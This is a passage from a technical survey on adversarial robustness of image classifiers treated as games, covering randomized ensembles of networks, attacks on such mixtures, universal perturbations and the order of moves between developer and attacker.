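The old attack now works only 90% of the time. The mixture also makes new attacks possible, such as moving a positive example from 0.7 to 0.3, where h₂ labels it negative. That move succeeds with probability 0.1, so an adversary who incurs the 0.2 penalty for it doesn't make it. Without the penalty, the adversary does, and the mixture becomes slightly worse than the single classifier. Standard robustness tests don't penalise the attacker, so the theorem doesn't imply that a mixture will score higher on them.

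### Mixed equilibria

Meunier and colleagues dropped the penalty and let both players randomise. They proved that the min-max and max-min values are then equal if the loss is non-negative and bounded, and takes the higher value wherever it jumps as the input changes. The error rate meets these conditions if a tie between labels counts as an error.

Under these conditions the adversary has an optimal strategy, and the classifier can get arbitrarily close to the common value. It can reach that value itself if the set of weights is compact and the loss takes the lower value wherever it jumps as the weights change. Continuous losses meet the second condition, but the error rate generally doesn't, so for the error rate the theorem guarantees only an approximate equilibrium unless the classifier chooses from a finite list of networks.

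If the game has a pure equilibrium, as in Pydi and Jog's two-class problem, one deterministic classifier does as well as any mixture, so equal values don't mean that randomising helps.

For universal perturbations, a mixed equilibrium follows from a theorem by Irving Glicksberg, which Gao and colleagues apply to per-instance attacks on a finite dataset. It states that a game has a mixed equilibrium if the players' sets of choices are compact and the payoff is continuous. As noted earlier, the universal game meets both conditions when the weights have a fixed limit. There are therefore a distribution μ over weights and a distribution ν over perturbations such that

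max_d E_{w∼μ} L(w, d) = V = min_w E_{d∼ν} L(w, d)

For a zero-sum game, the proof can go as follows:

1. Replace each player's set of choices by a fine grid. The resulting game is finite, so it has a mixed equilibrium by John von Neumann's minimax theorem.
2. Because L is continuous on compact sets, it changes little between neighbouring grid points. In the full game, neither player can therefore gain much by deviating from the grid equilibrium.
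3. Refine the grids repeatedly. Some subsequence of the equilibrium distributions converges, and the possible gain from deviating shrinks to zero, so the limit is an equilibrium of the full game.

The argument doesn't need convexity, so it covers deep networks, but it gives no practical way to find the equilibrium. Even a grid with only two values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image would contain 2³⁰⁷² perturbations, a number with 925 digits.

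Glicksberg's theorem applies to a continuous loss such as cross-entropy, but not to the error rate. For the error rate, the reasoning behind Meunier and colleagues' theorem carries over to universal attacks and gives an approximate equilibrium.

### Keeping the draw hidden

The adversary may know all the networks and their probabilities, but not which network will process the next input. Hiding the draw can only help the classifier:

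max_d E_{w∼μ} L(w, d) ≤ E_{w∼μ} max_d L(w, d)

On the left-hand side, the adversary has to choose one perturbation for the whole mixture, while on the right-hand side it sees which network was drawn and chooses the worst perturbation for that network. The right-hand side is an average of the worst-case losses of single networks, so it can't be lower than the min-max value. Randomising therefore gives the classifier no advantage over moving first with a single network if the adversary can see the draw.

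The system also has to draw again for each query. If it kept the same network all day, an attacker might identify it from its answers. In the shift example, one query at the point 0 is enough, because the threshold −0.6 labels it positive and 0.6 labels it negative. The attacker could then use the shift that defeats the threshold in use. As Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) stress in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, the draw must also be independent of the input, or the attacker could influence it.

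An attacker who needs only one success can keep trying against fresh draws of the classifier. If a perturbed input fools the mixture half the time, at least one of three attempts succeeds with probability 87.5%. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, acknowledge this threat but study the average error. The average is a reasonable measure for a sticker on a camera that affects thousands of pictures, but less so if a single mistake can cause an accident.

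### Training a mixture of networks

Pinot and colleagues based a training method on their second theorem. They train one network with per-instance adversarial training, attack it, and train a second network in the ordinary way on the attacked images. In their main test, the classifier was a mixture that used the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with 0.2. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8, they reported 55% accuracy for the mixture under a PGD attack adapted to it, compared with 42% for the first network alone. Clean accuracy was 80% for the mixture and 83% for the first network.

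Meunier and colleagues proposed three algorithms, one of which keeps a list of L networks fixed and learns only their probabilities. At each step it finds the best attack on the current mixture, measures each network's loss under that attack, and shifts probability towards the networks with lower losses. If the loss is at most M and every attack is optimal, the best mixture found in T steps is within 2M√L/√T of the optimum. For four networks and a loss of at most 1, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 takes 1,600 steps. However, finding an optimal attack is usually NP-hard.

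Their second algorithm replaces the worst attack with an average over random perturbations that gives more weight to harmful ones. This makes the problem of choosing the probabilities smooth and convex, but random sampling is unlikely to find a harmful perturbation in an image space of thousands of dimensions.

The third algorithm trains the networks as well as their probabilities, and has no guarantee. For each batch, it attacks the current mixture and updates one randomly chosen network on the attacked images. Occasionally it updates the probabilities instead. On CIFAR-10, mixtures of ResNet-18 networks were just over 1 percentage point more accurate under attack than a single adversarially trained network, with no loss of clean accuracy. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four.

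In *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023), Xie, Zhang and colleagues update all the networks in the mixture and their probabilities at every step. Their attack is PGD with added random noise, which makes the adversary random too. In theory the attack targets the average of all past mixtures, as in fictitious play, but in their image experiments it targeted only the latest mixture.

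An idealised version of the algorithm, which runs in continuous time and starts with a distribution covering every permitted setting of the weights, provably approaches a mixed equilibrium at a rate of roughly 1/T. To reach this rate, the networks must move at a speed proportional to 1/T², so they barely change, and almost all the progress comes from adjusting their probabilities. A mixture of four networks can't cover the space of weights in this way, so the proof barely applies to the practical algorithm.

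Xie and colleagues compared the methods under the same pair of strong gradient attacks at radius 8:

| Training | CIFAR-10, attacked / clean | CIFAR-100, attacked / clean |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 47.6 / 80.6% | 23.2 / 54.1% |
| Pinot and colleagues, two networks | 45.0 / 80.6% | 22.5 / 52.5% |
| Meunier and colleagues, four networks | 47.3 / 79.2% | 24.2 / 54.2% |
| Xie and colleagues, four networks | 49.4 / 81.6% | 25.5 / 55.6% |

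On CIFAR-10, their own method gained about 2 points over a single network and took more than four times as long per training step. The other two methods did slightly worse than a single network. Pinot and colleagues' mixture scored 53.3% under an attack on the cross-entropy loss but only 45.2% under an attack on a different loss, so its apparent advantage depended on the attack.

### Attacks that miss

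Dbouk and Shanbhag had already explained in 2022 why such tests can mislead. An adapted PGD attack follows the gradient of the mixture's expected loss. For linear classifiers, this amounts to attacking an average classifier that may not be in the mixture.

Suppose the input is the origin of a plane. One classifier makes a mistake when the first coordinate reaches 1, and the other when the second coordinate reaches 1. The mixture uses each half the time. With a Euclidean radius of 1.2, the attacker can move the input to (1.2, 0) and fool the first classifier, so the true accuracy is 50%. But the expected logistic loss is higher on the diagonal, at about (0.85, 0.85), where neither classifier makes a mistake. PGD started at the origin moves along the diagonal, so the measured accuracy is 100%. More gradient steps wouldn't help, because the attack is maximising the wrong quantity. In one of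 Dbouk and Shanbhag's experiments, ten random restarts made PGD slightly weaker.

Their alternative, called ARC, goes through the networks one at a time, starting with the most probable. For each, it estimates the nearest decision boundary and adds just enough perturbation to cross it. It keeps the change only if the mixture's expected accuracy doesn't rise. For a mixture of two-class linear classifiers that all label the input correctly, they proved that ARC finds a harmful perturbation whenever one exists.

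They trained mixtures with Pinot and colleagues' method and measured accuracy under both attacks. The radius was 8, except for ImageNet, where it was 4.

| Network and data | Single network, PGD | Mixture, adapted PGD | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

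In every case the mixture looked much better than the single network under PGD but was worse under ARC. A mixture of three networks trained to have different weaknesses did even worse, with only 14.9% accuracy under ARC, although each network resisted about 87% of the attacks made for the others. On average, a single perturbation fooled about 2.5 of the three networks.

ARC may not be the strongest possible attack on mixtures. *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers* (Gnecco-Heredia and colleagues, 2023) argues that existing attacks on mixtures lack at least one of two desirable geometric properties, and proposes a new attack with guarantees for two-class linear classifiers. Accuracies measured with ARC are therefore still only upper bounds on robust accuracy.

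### When a random draw helps

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when a mixture of two classifiers beats both of its members. Let η₁ and η₂ be their error rates under per-instance attack. Let q be the share of inputs on which the adversary can fool either classifier but can't fool both with the same perturbation. Mixing helps if and only if

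q > |η₁ − η₂|

The best mixture then uses each classifier half the time and has an error of (η₁ + η₂ − q)/2. If the condition fails, the developer does best by always using the better classifier.

Pinot and colleagues' method does badly on this test because its second network has no robustness, so η₂ = 1. Since q can't exceed η₁, the mixture's error is at least 1/2 or η₁, whichever is smaller. The first network's error was above 1/2 in both the original CIFAR-10 experiment and the ResNet-20 replication, so no mixture could have had a true accuracy above 50%. The accuracies of 55% and 61.1% measured with PGD were therefore overestimates.

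Dbouk and Shanbhag therefore designed a method that keeps every network robust. The first network comes from ordinary adversarial training. Each new network begins as a copy of the previous one and trains on attacks against the whole mixture, including the new network. The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under an improved version of ARC.

| Classifier | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy |
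|---|---|---|
| One network | 48.7% | 81.0% |
| Random draw from four separately trained networks | 51.4% | 81.0% |
| Random draw from four networks, new method | 52.1% | 83.5% |
| Four networks combined deterministically | 52.2% | 85.1% |

Most of the gain in robustness comes from choosing at random among several robust networks, however the developer trains them. The deterministic ensemble, which adds up the outputs of all four networks, is just as robust, so the main advantage of randomising in this experiment was that it needed a quarter of the computation per prediction.

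Gnecco Heredia and colleagues generalised the two-classifier condition to any mixture. For each input, they add up the probabilities of all the classifiers that the adversary could fool separately, then subtract the largest total probability of classifiers that it could fool with a single perturbation. They call the difference the "matching penny gap", after the game in which one player tries to match the other's coin. The mixture's error is the average error of its members minus the average gap. In one of their examples, the best linear classifier has an error of 1/3, while an equal mixture of two linear classifiers has an error of 1/4.

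With two classes, however, some deterministic classifier is always at least as good as the mixture. Let h(x) be the probability that the mixture labels x positive, and consider the deterministic rules "label x positive if h(x) > α" for α between 0 and 1. Against a positive example, the adversary does best by moving to the reachable point where h is lowest, whatever α is. If h is 0.7 there, the mixture errs with probability 0.3, and so do 30% of the deterministic rules, those with α of at least 0.7. The mixture's error is thus the average error of these rules, and at least one of them must do as well as the average. For a mixture of networks, such a rule is a weighted vote. In the linear example, the vote can beat every linear classifier because it isn't linear. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) likewise describes a general method for converting classifiers that add random noise to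 their inputs into deterministic ones while retaining their performance.

With three classes, randomising can help even if the classifier may use any rule. In one simple case, each class has one example, the examples are at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2, and the adversary can move each example by up to 1. The adversary can move any two examples to the midpoint between them, but can't bring all three together. A deterministic classifier gives each midpoint one label, so at most one class is safe from attack and the error is at least 2/3. Picking at random between the two possible labels at each midpoint lowers the error to 1/2. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) use graph theory to study problems with more than two classes, and their findings suggest that randomisation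 can be crucial for robustness there.

Randomising can help against universal perturbations even with two classes. The argument for deterministic rules fails because the adversary must use one perturbation for all examples, and the worst one may depend on α. In the shift example, mixing the thresholds −0.6 and 0.6 produces only those two thresholds as deterministic rules, and each has a higher worst-case error than the mixture. By contrast, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that classifiers with parallel decision boundaries, such as these thresholds, never gain from mixing under per-instance attacks.

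The condition for a mixture of two networks to help also changes. If both networks have the same worst-case universal error, an equal mixture has a lower one exactly when no single perturbation is worst for both. Real networks may often meet this condition, but the gain could be small because universal perturbations transfer between networks. For example, the perturbation that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for VGG-19 would fool an equal mixture of VGG-19 and any one of their other five networks at least 65% of the time, and a perturbation optimised against the mixture could fool it more often. The experiments on mixtures described above all used per-instance attacks, so they don't show how much randomising would help trained networks against universal attacks.

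## When the adversary commits first

In the adversary-first game, the developer sees the attacker's perturbation before training the classifier. The attacker therefore has to find the perturbation that still does the most damage after the developer has trained the best classifier against it. Randomising the classifier, by contrast, hides part of the developer's choice from the attacker.

Suppose d* solves this max-min problem and its value is v. Then every classifier w in the permitted class satisfies

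L(w, d*) ≥ min L(w′, d*) over all w′ = v

The attacker is therefore guaranteed to cause a loss of at least v without knowing which classifier it will face, even if the developer trained that classifier on d*. An attack optimised against a single network has no such guarantee.

For universal perturbations, the guarantee may be weak because a flexible classifier that knows the shift can cancel it. In the two-point shift example, v is 0 at every radius. The attacker does better if the same classifier must also label unperturbed inputs correctly. A shift of 2 moves the negative example from −1 to +1, where the clean positive example lies. No rule can label both correctly, so at any radius of 2 or more the attacker can force at least one error among the four clean and shifted examples. For a shift d smaller than 2, the threshold d/2 labels all four correctly.

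A low v is not evidence of robustness, because the max-min problem allows a different classifier for each perturbation, while a robust classifier has to withstand all of them. For example, the threshold that cancels the shift +1.5 misclassifies one of the two examples under the shift −1.5 and even on clean data.

### Adversarial example games

Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, turned the max-min problem into a method of attack. Their attacker can neither inspect the target network nor send it queries. It knows a class to which the target belongs, such as all networks of one architecture, and has data similar to the target's training data. The attacker trains a classifier f of its own together with a generator g, a network that produces a perturbed version of each image:

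max_g min_f E[ℓ(f(g(x, y, z)), y)] + λ E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

The generator also receives a random number z, so it can perturb the same image in different ways. The second term rewards f for labelling clean images correctly. Bose and colleagues found this term essential for the strongest attacks, because it directs the generator towards classifiers that someone might use.

The generator perturbs each instance separately, and f has no access to the next value of z, so the attacker commits to a mixed strategy but keeps the draw secret. Bose and colleagues prove that the order of moves makes no difference if the loss is convex in the classifier's output, the generator can be any function that keeps perturbations within the radius, and the class of classifiers is convex. The last condition holds for the class of all functions and for linear classifiers with fixed features, but not for networks of a given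 architecture.

The best attack depends on the type of classifier. Against linear classifiers, the optimal generator adds one vector to all positive examples and the opposite vector to all negative ones, as in Balcan and colleagues' linear game. The proof assumes that the optimal classifier gives every feature a nonzero weight. This assumption excludes the non-robust features that made best responses cycle. In an experiment with two crescent-shaped classes, the best attack on linear classifiers again moved each class as a whole, while the best attack on polynomial classifiers pushed the tips of the crescents together.

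A larger class can only lower v, because it gives the developer more possible replies. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) describes a similar trade-off for universal perturbations. It optimises one perturbation against a pool drawn from seven models that analyse tissue images, switching models every eight steps. With a larger pool, the perturbation works more evenly on models outside the pool but does less damage to each model inside it.

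In Bose and colleagues' training program, the generator takes up to 20 steps on a batch, stopping early if it fools the classifier f, and then f takes one step. The slower player, here the classifier, tends to act as the leader, so this schedule fits poorly with the max-min formula, in which the generator leads. The mismatch would be harmless if the two sequential games had the same value, but this isn't guaranteed for neural networks.

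They tested the attack on CIFAR-10 at a radius of about 8, against architectures the attacker had not used in training. The table gives error rates for some combinations.

| Attacker's network | Target | No attack | Best earlier attack | Adversarial example game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | 11.2% | 77.4% | 93.8% |
| ResNet-18 | Wide ResNet | 6.8% | 74.0% | 80.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | Inception-V3 | 9.9% | 71.6% | 92.7% |
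| VGG-16 | Wide ResNet | 6.8% | 58.8% | 85.2% |

The method was less reliable when the attacker trained on a Wide ResNet. It then caused an error rate of only 40.8% on VGG-16, while the best earlier attack caused 69.1%, although a revised version of the method reached 86.2%. When the attacker knew the target's architecture and had its full training data, simpler attacks caused error rates of 99.9%, compared with 98.5% for the game.

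Adversarially trained networks resisted the attack much better. On a network trained against PGD, the attack raised the error rate from 12.9% to 21.6%. On four networks that had trained on perturbations made for other models, the error rate reached between 41% and 52%. None of the targets had trained on the generator's own output, so these experiments measure how well the attack transfers, not how much damage it would do after the retraining that the max-min formula allows.

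Transfer also depends on how similar the networks are. In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), a per-instance adversary trained against one residual network transferred much better to other residual networks than to vision transformers.

### The dynamic maximin attack

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, brought a max-min formula to universal perturbations. Their method, DM-UAP, starts from an ordinary trained network and a random perturbation. For each batch of 125 images, the program does the following:

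1. It copies the network and takes ten gradient steps on the copy's weights to lower its loss on the clean images, staying within a set distance of the original weights.
2. It takes ten steps on the images themselves to lower the adjusted network's loss further, again within a set distance.
3. It adds the current perturbation to the adjusted images, takes one step on the perturbation to raise the loss, and clips the result to a radius of 10.
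4. It discards the adjusted weights and images, and keeps the perturbation.

The program makes 20 passes through the data and widens both distance limits with each pass. The attack was weaker when the limits stayed at their full size throughout.

Despite its name, the method doesn't solve the adversary-first game. Steps 1 and 2 don't use the perturbation, so the network becomes more confident about clean images but never adapts to the attack. As Zhang and colleagues note, a program could in principle compute all the adjusted networks and images beforehand and use them as a fixed training set, though this would take too much memory. So the attacker moves last, in response to a collection of strengthened opponents.

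Zhang and colleagues' DM-UAP puts the perturbation in the outer optimization, reversing the order in Shafahi and colleagues' UAT. UAT also trains the weights on perturbed images and keeps them, whereas DM-UAP discards its weights.

To measure the gain, Zhang and colleagues made perturbations for each of five ImageNet networks and tested each perturbation on all five. The table gives fooling rates averaged over all 25 combinations, including the five in which perturbations were tested on the network they were made for.

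| Attack | 500 training images | 10,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues' gradient attack | 37.8% | 63.2% |
| AT-UAP (adjusts images only) | 56.3% | 65.1% |
| SGA (combines gradients from small batches) | 53.8% | 67.9% |
| DM-UAP | 66.0% | 70.6% |

Zhang and colleagues report that, with 500 images, DM-UAP beats SGA by 12.1 percentage points and AT-UAP, the stronger of the two in that setting, by 9.7. With 10,000 images, its lead over SGA shrinks to 2.8 points, so the method helps most when the attacker has little data. On VGG-16, DM-UAP took 2 hours and 21 minutes, compared with 1 hour and 29 minutes for SGA and 28 minutes for the plain gradient attack.

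The targets were ordinary networks, sometimes defended by input processing such as JPEG compression. It is unknown how well these perturbations would work against a network trained with UAT or retrained on the perturbations.

*Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026) comes closer to a true max-min attack. It adjusts the attacker's own network to lower its loss on both the clean and perturbed images, while changing the perturbation to raise that loss. But it computes a separate perturbation for each image, and it updates the network and the perturbation simultaneously for only a few steps before restoring the network's original weights.

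### Who moves first in practice

A developer who releases a model's weights moves first, since attackers can then study the model for as long as they like. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, point out that the developer also moves first when attackers can only query the model, because the attackers can still adapt to its answers. If attackers can neither see the weights nor query the model, and must prepare the attack on a substitute model, the game is simultaneous.

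Fenaux and colleagues measured the cost to the developer of revealing a single fact, whether the model has a defence against adversarial attacks. They tested nine per-instance attacks on 181 models. The attacker chose an ordinary or a defended substitute, and the developer chose an ordinary or a defended target. One of the attacks, VNI-FGSM, caused these average error rates on ImageNet:

| Attacker's substitute | Ordinary target | Defended target |
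|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Defended | 34.8% | 36.4% |

If the developer commits first, the defended model is the better choice, with an error of 36.4%. If both choose at once, the developer should use the ordinary model about 22% of the time, which lowers the expected error to 36.1%. If the attacker had to reveal its substitute first, it would pick the defended one, the developer would respond with the ordinary model, and the error would be 34.8%.

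Across 18 combinations of attack and dataset, committing openly raised the error in 11, by at most 1.04 percentage points. The effect is small partly because the attacker learns little. Releasing the weights would reveal far more, so these figures don't measure how that would affect the error.

An attacker who prints a patch or puts a sticker on a camera may have moved first. The developer can then collect pictures that contain the pattern and retrain the model on them, while the pattern stays the same. Some defences go further and update the model on each batch of incoming images before labelling them.

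Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, showed that moving second in this way may bring little benefit. One such defence, DENT, adjusts a few of the network's parameters to make its predictions on the batch more confident. Under an attack designed for fixed models, DENT appeared to improve robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 percentage points over adversarial training alone. Chen and colleagues used an attacker that knows the update rule and looks for inputs that fool a whole set of models the update might produce. Against this attack, the improvement was less than 3 points.

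This is consistent with the rule that the second player has the advantage, because the rule assumes a best response. DENT doesn't know the correct labels and changes only part of the network, so its reply can be far from optimal. In Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021), *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning*, a stronger reply that retrains much more of the model on the incoming batch raised accuracy under the strongest attack tested from 41.1% to 53.5%, though it took a lot of computation. All these attacks were per-instance. A universal perturbation might be easier to counter, since the developer would have to estimate only one vector from the whole batch.

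### How speed decides who leads

When both sides can keep changing their choices, the order of moves depends on how fast each one adapts. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, where people alter their data to get a better decision from a model. One of their examples is a spam filter. If the filter stays the same for months, spammers can tailor their emails to it, so the filter's owner leads. If the owner retrains it every few hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead, and their best strategy is to choose emails that will still get through after the filter is retrained.

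As in gradient training, the slower player acts as the leader, because it has to anticipate the faster one's best response. Zrnic and colleagues proved that simple learning rules can reach the solution of either sequential game, depending on the speed the model's owner chooses. The proofs require one player to be much faster than the other, and they make assumptions about the losses, including convexity, that deep networks don't generally meet. Most work on such problems still lets the model's owner lead. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) does so too, but replaces fully rational agents with psychologically biased ones.

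Zrnic and colleagues also found that both sides can prefer the order in which the owner follows. Their linear regression example is easiest to see with one feature x, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The true outcome is x plus noise, and the model predicts θx. The agents all add the same amount μ, up to 2, to their feature in order to raise their predictions. This is formally a universal perturbation. Apart from the noise, the owner's expected loss is

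½(1 − θ)² + ½μ²θ²

and the best reply to a known μ is θ = 1/(1 + μ²).

If the owner commits first, the agents add the full 2 whenever θ is positive. The owner therefore chooses θ = 0.2 and has a loss of 0.4, and the agents raise their predictions by 0.4. If the agents commit first, they gain μ/(1 + μ²), which is highest at μ = 1. They stop at 1 because a larger change would make the owner rely less on the feature. Their gain rises to 0.5, and the owner's loss falls to 0.25.

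This result doesn't carry over directly to adversarial attacks, because the agents pursue their own aims and don't care about the owner's loss. A hostile attacker who wants that loss to be as high as possible has no reason to hold back:

| Aim of the other player | Owner's loss when committing first | Owner's loss when following |
|---|---|---|
| Raise its own predictions | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Raise the owner's loss | 0.40 | 0.40 |

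The hostile attacker adds 2 whether it moves first or second, and the owner's best reply is θ = 0.2. These two choices therefore form a pure equilibrium, and the owner gains nothing by moving second.

The shift example at radius 1.5 has no pure equilibrium, so a developer can gain by retraining quickly. Suppose the attacker switches between +1.5 and −1.5 once a week, and the developer needs a fraction r of the week to retrain the threshold. The error is 1/2 until retraining finishes and 0 afterwards, so it averages r/2. Choosing randomly between the thresholds 0.6 and −0.6 gives an expected error of at most 1/4 without retraining. Retraining after each switch is therefore better than randomising only if it takes less than half the week. If it takes the whole week, the average error is 1/2, the same as for a developer who commits first to a single threshold.
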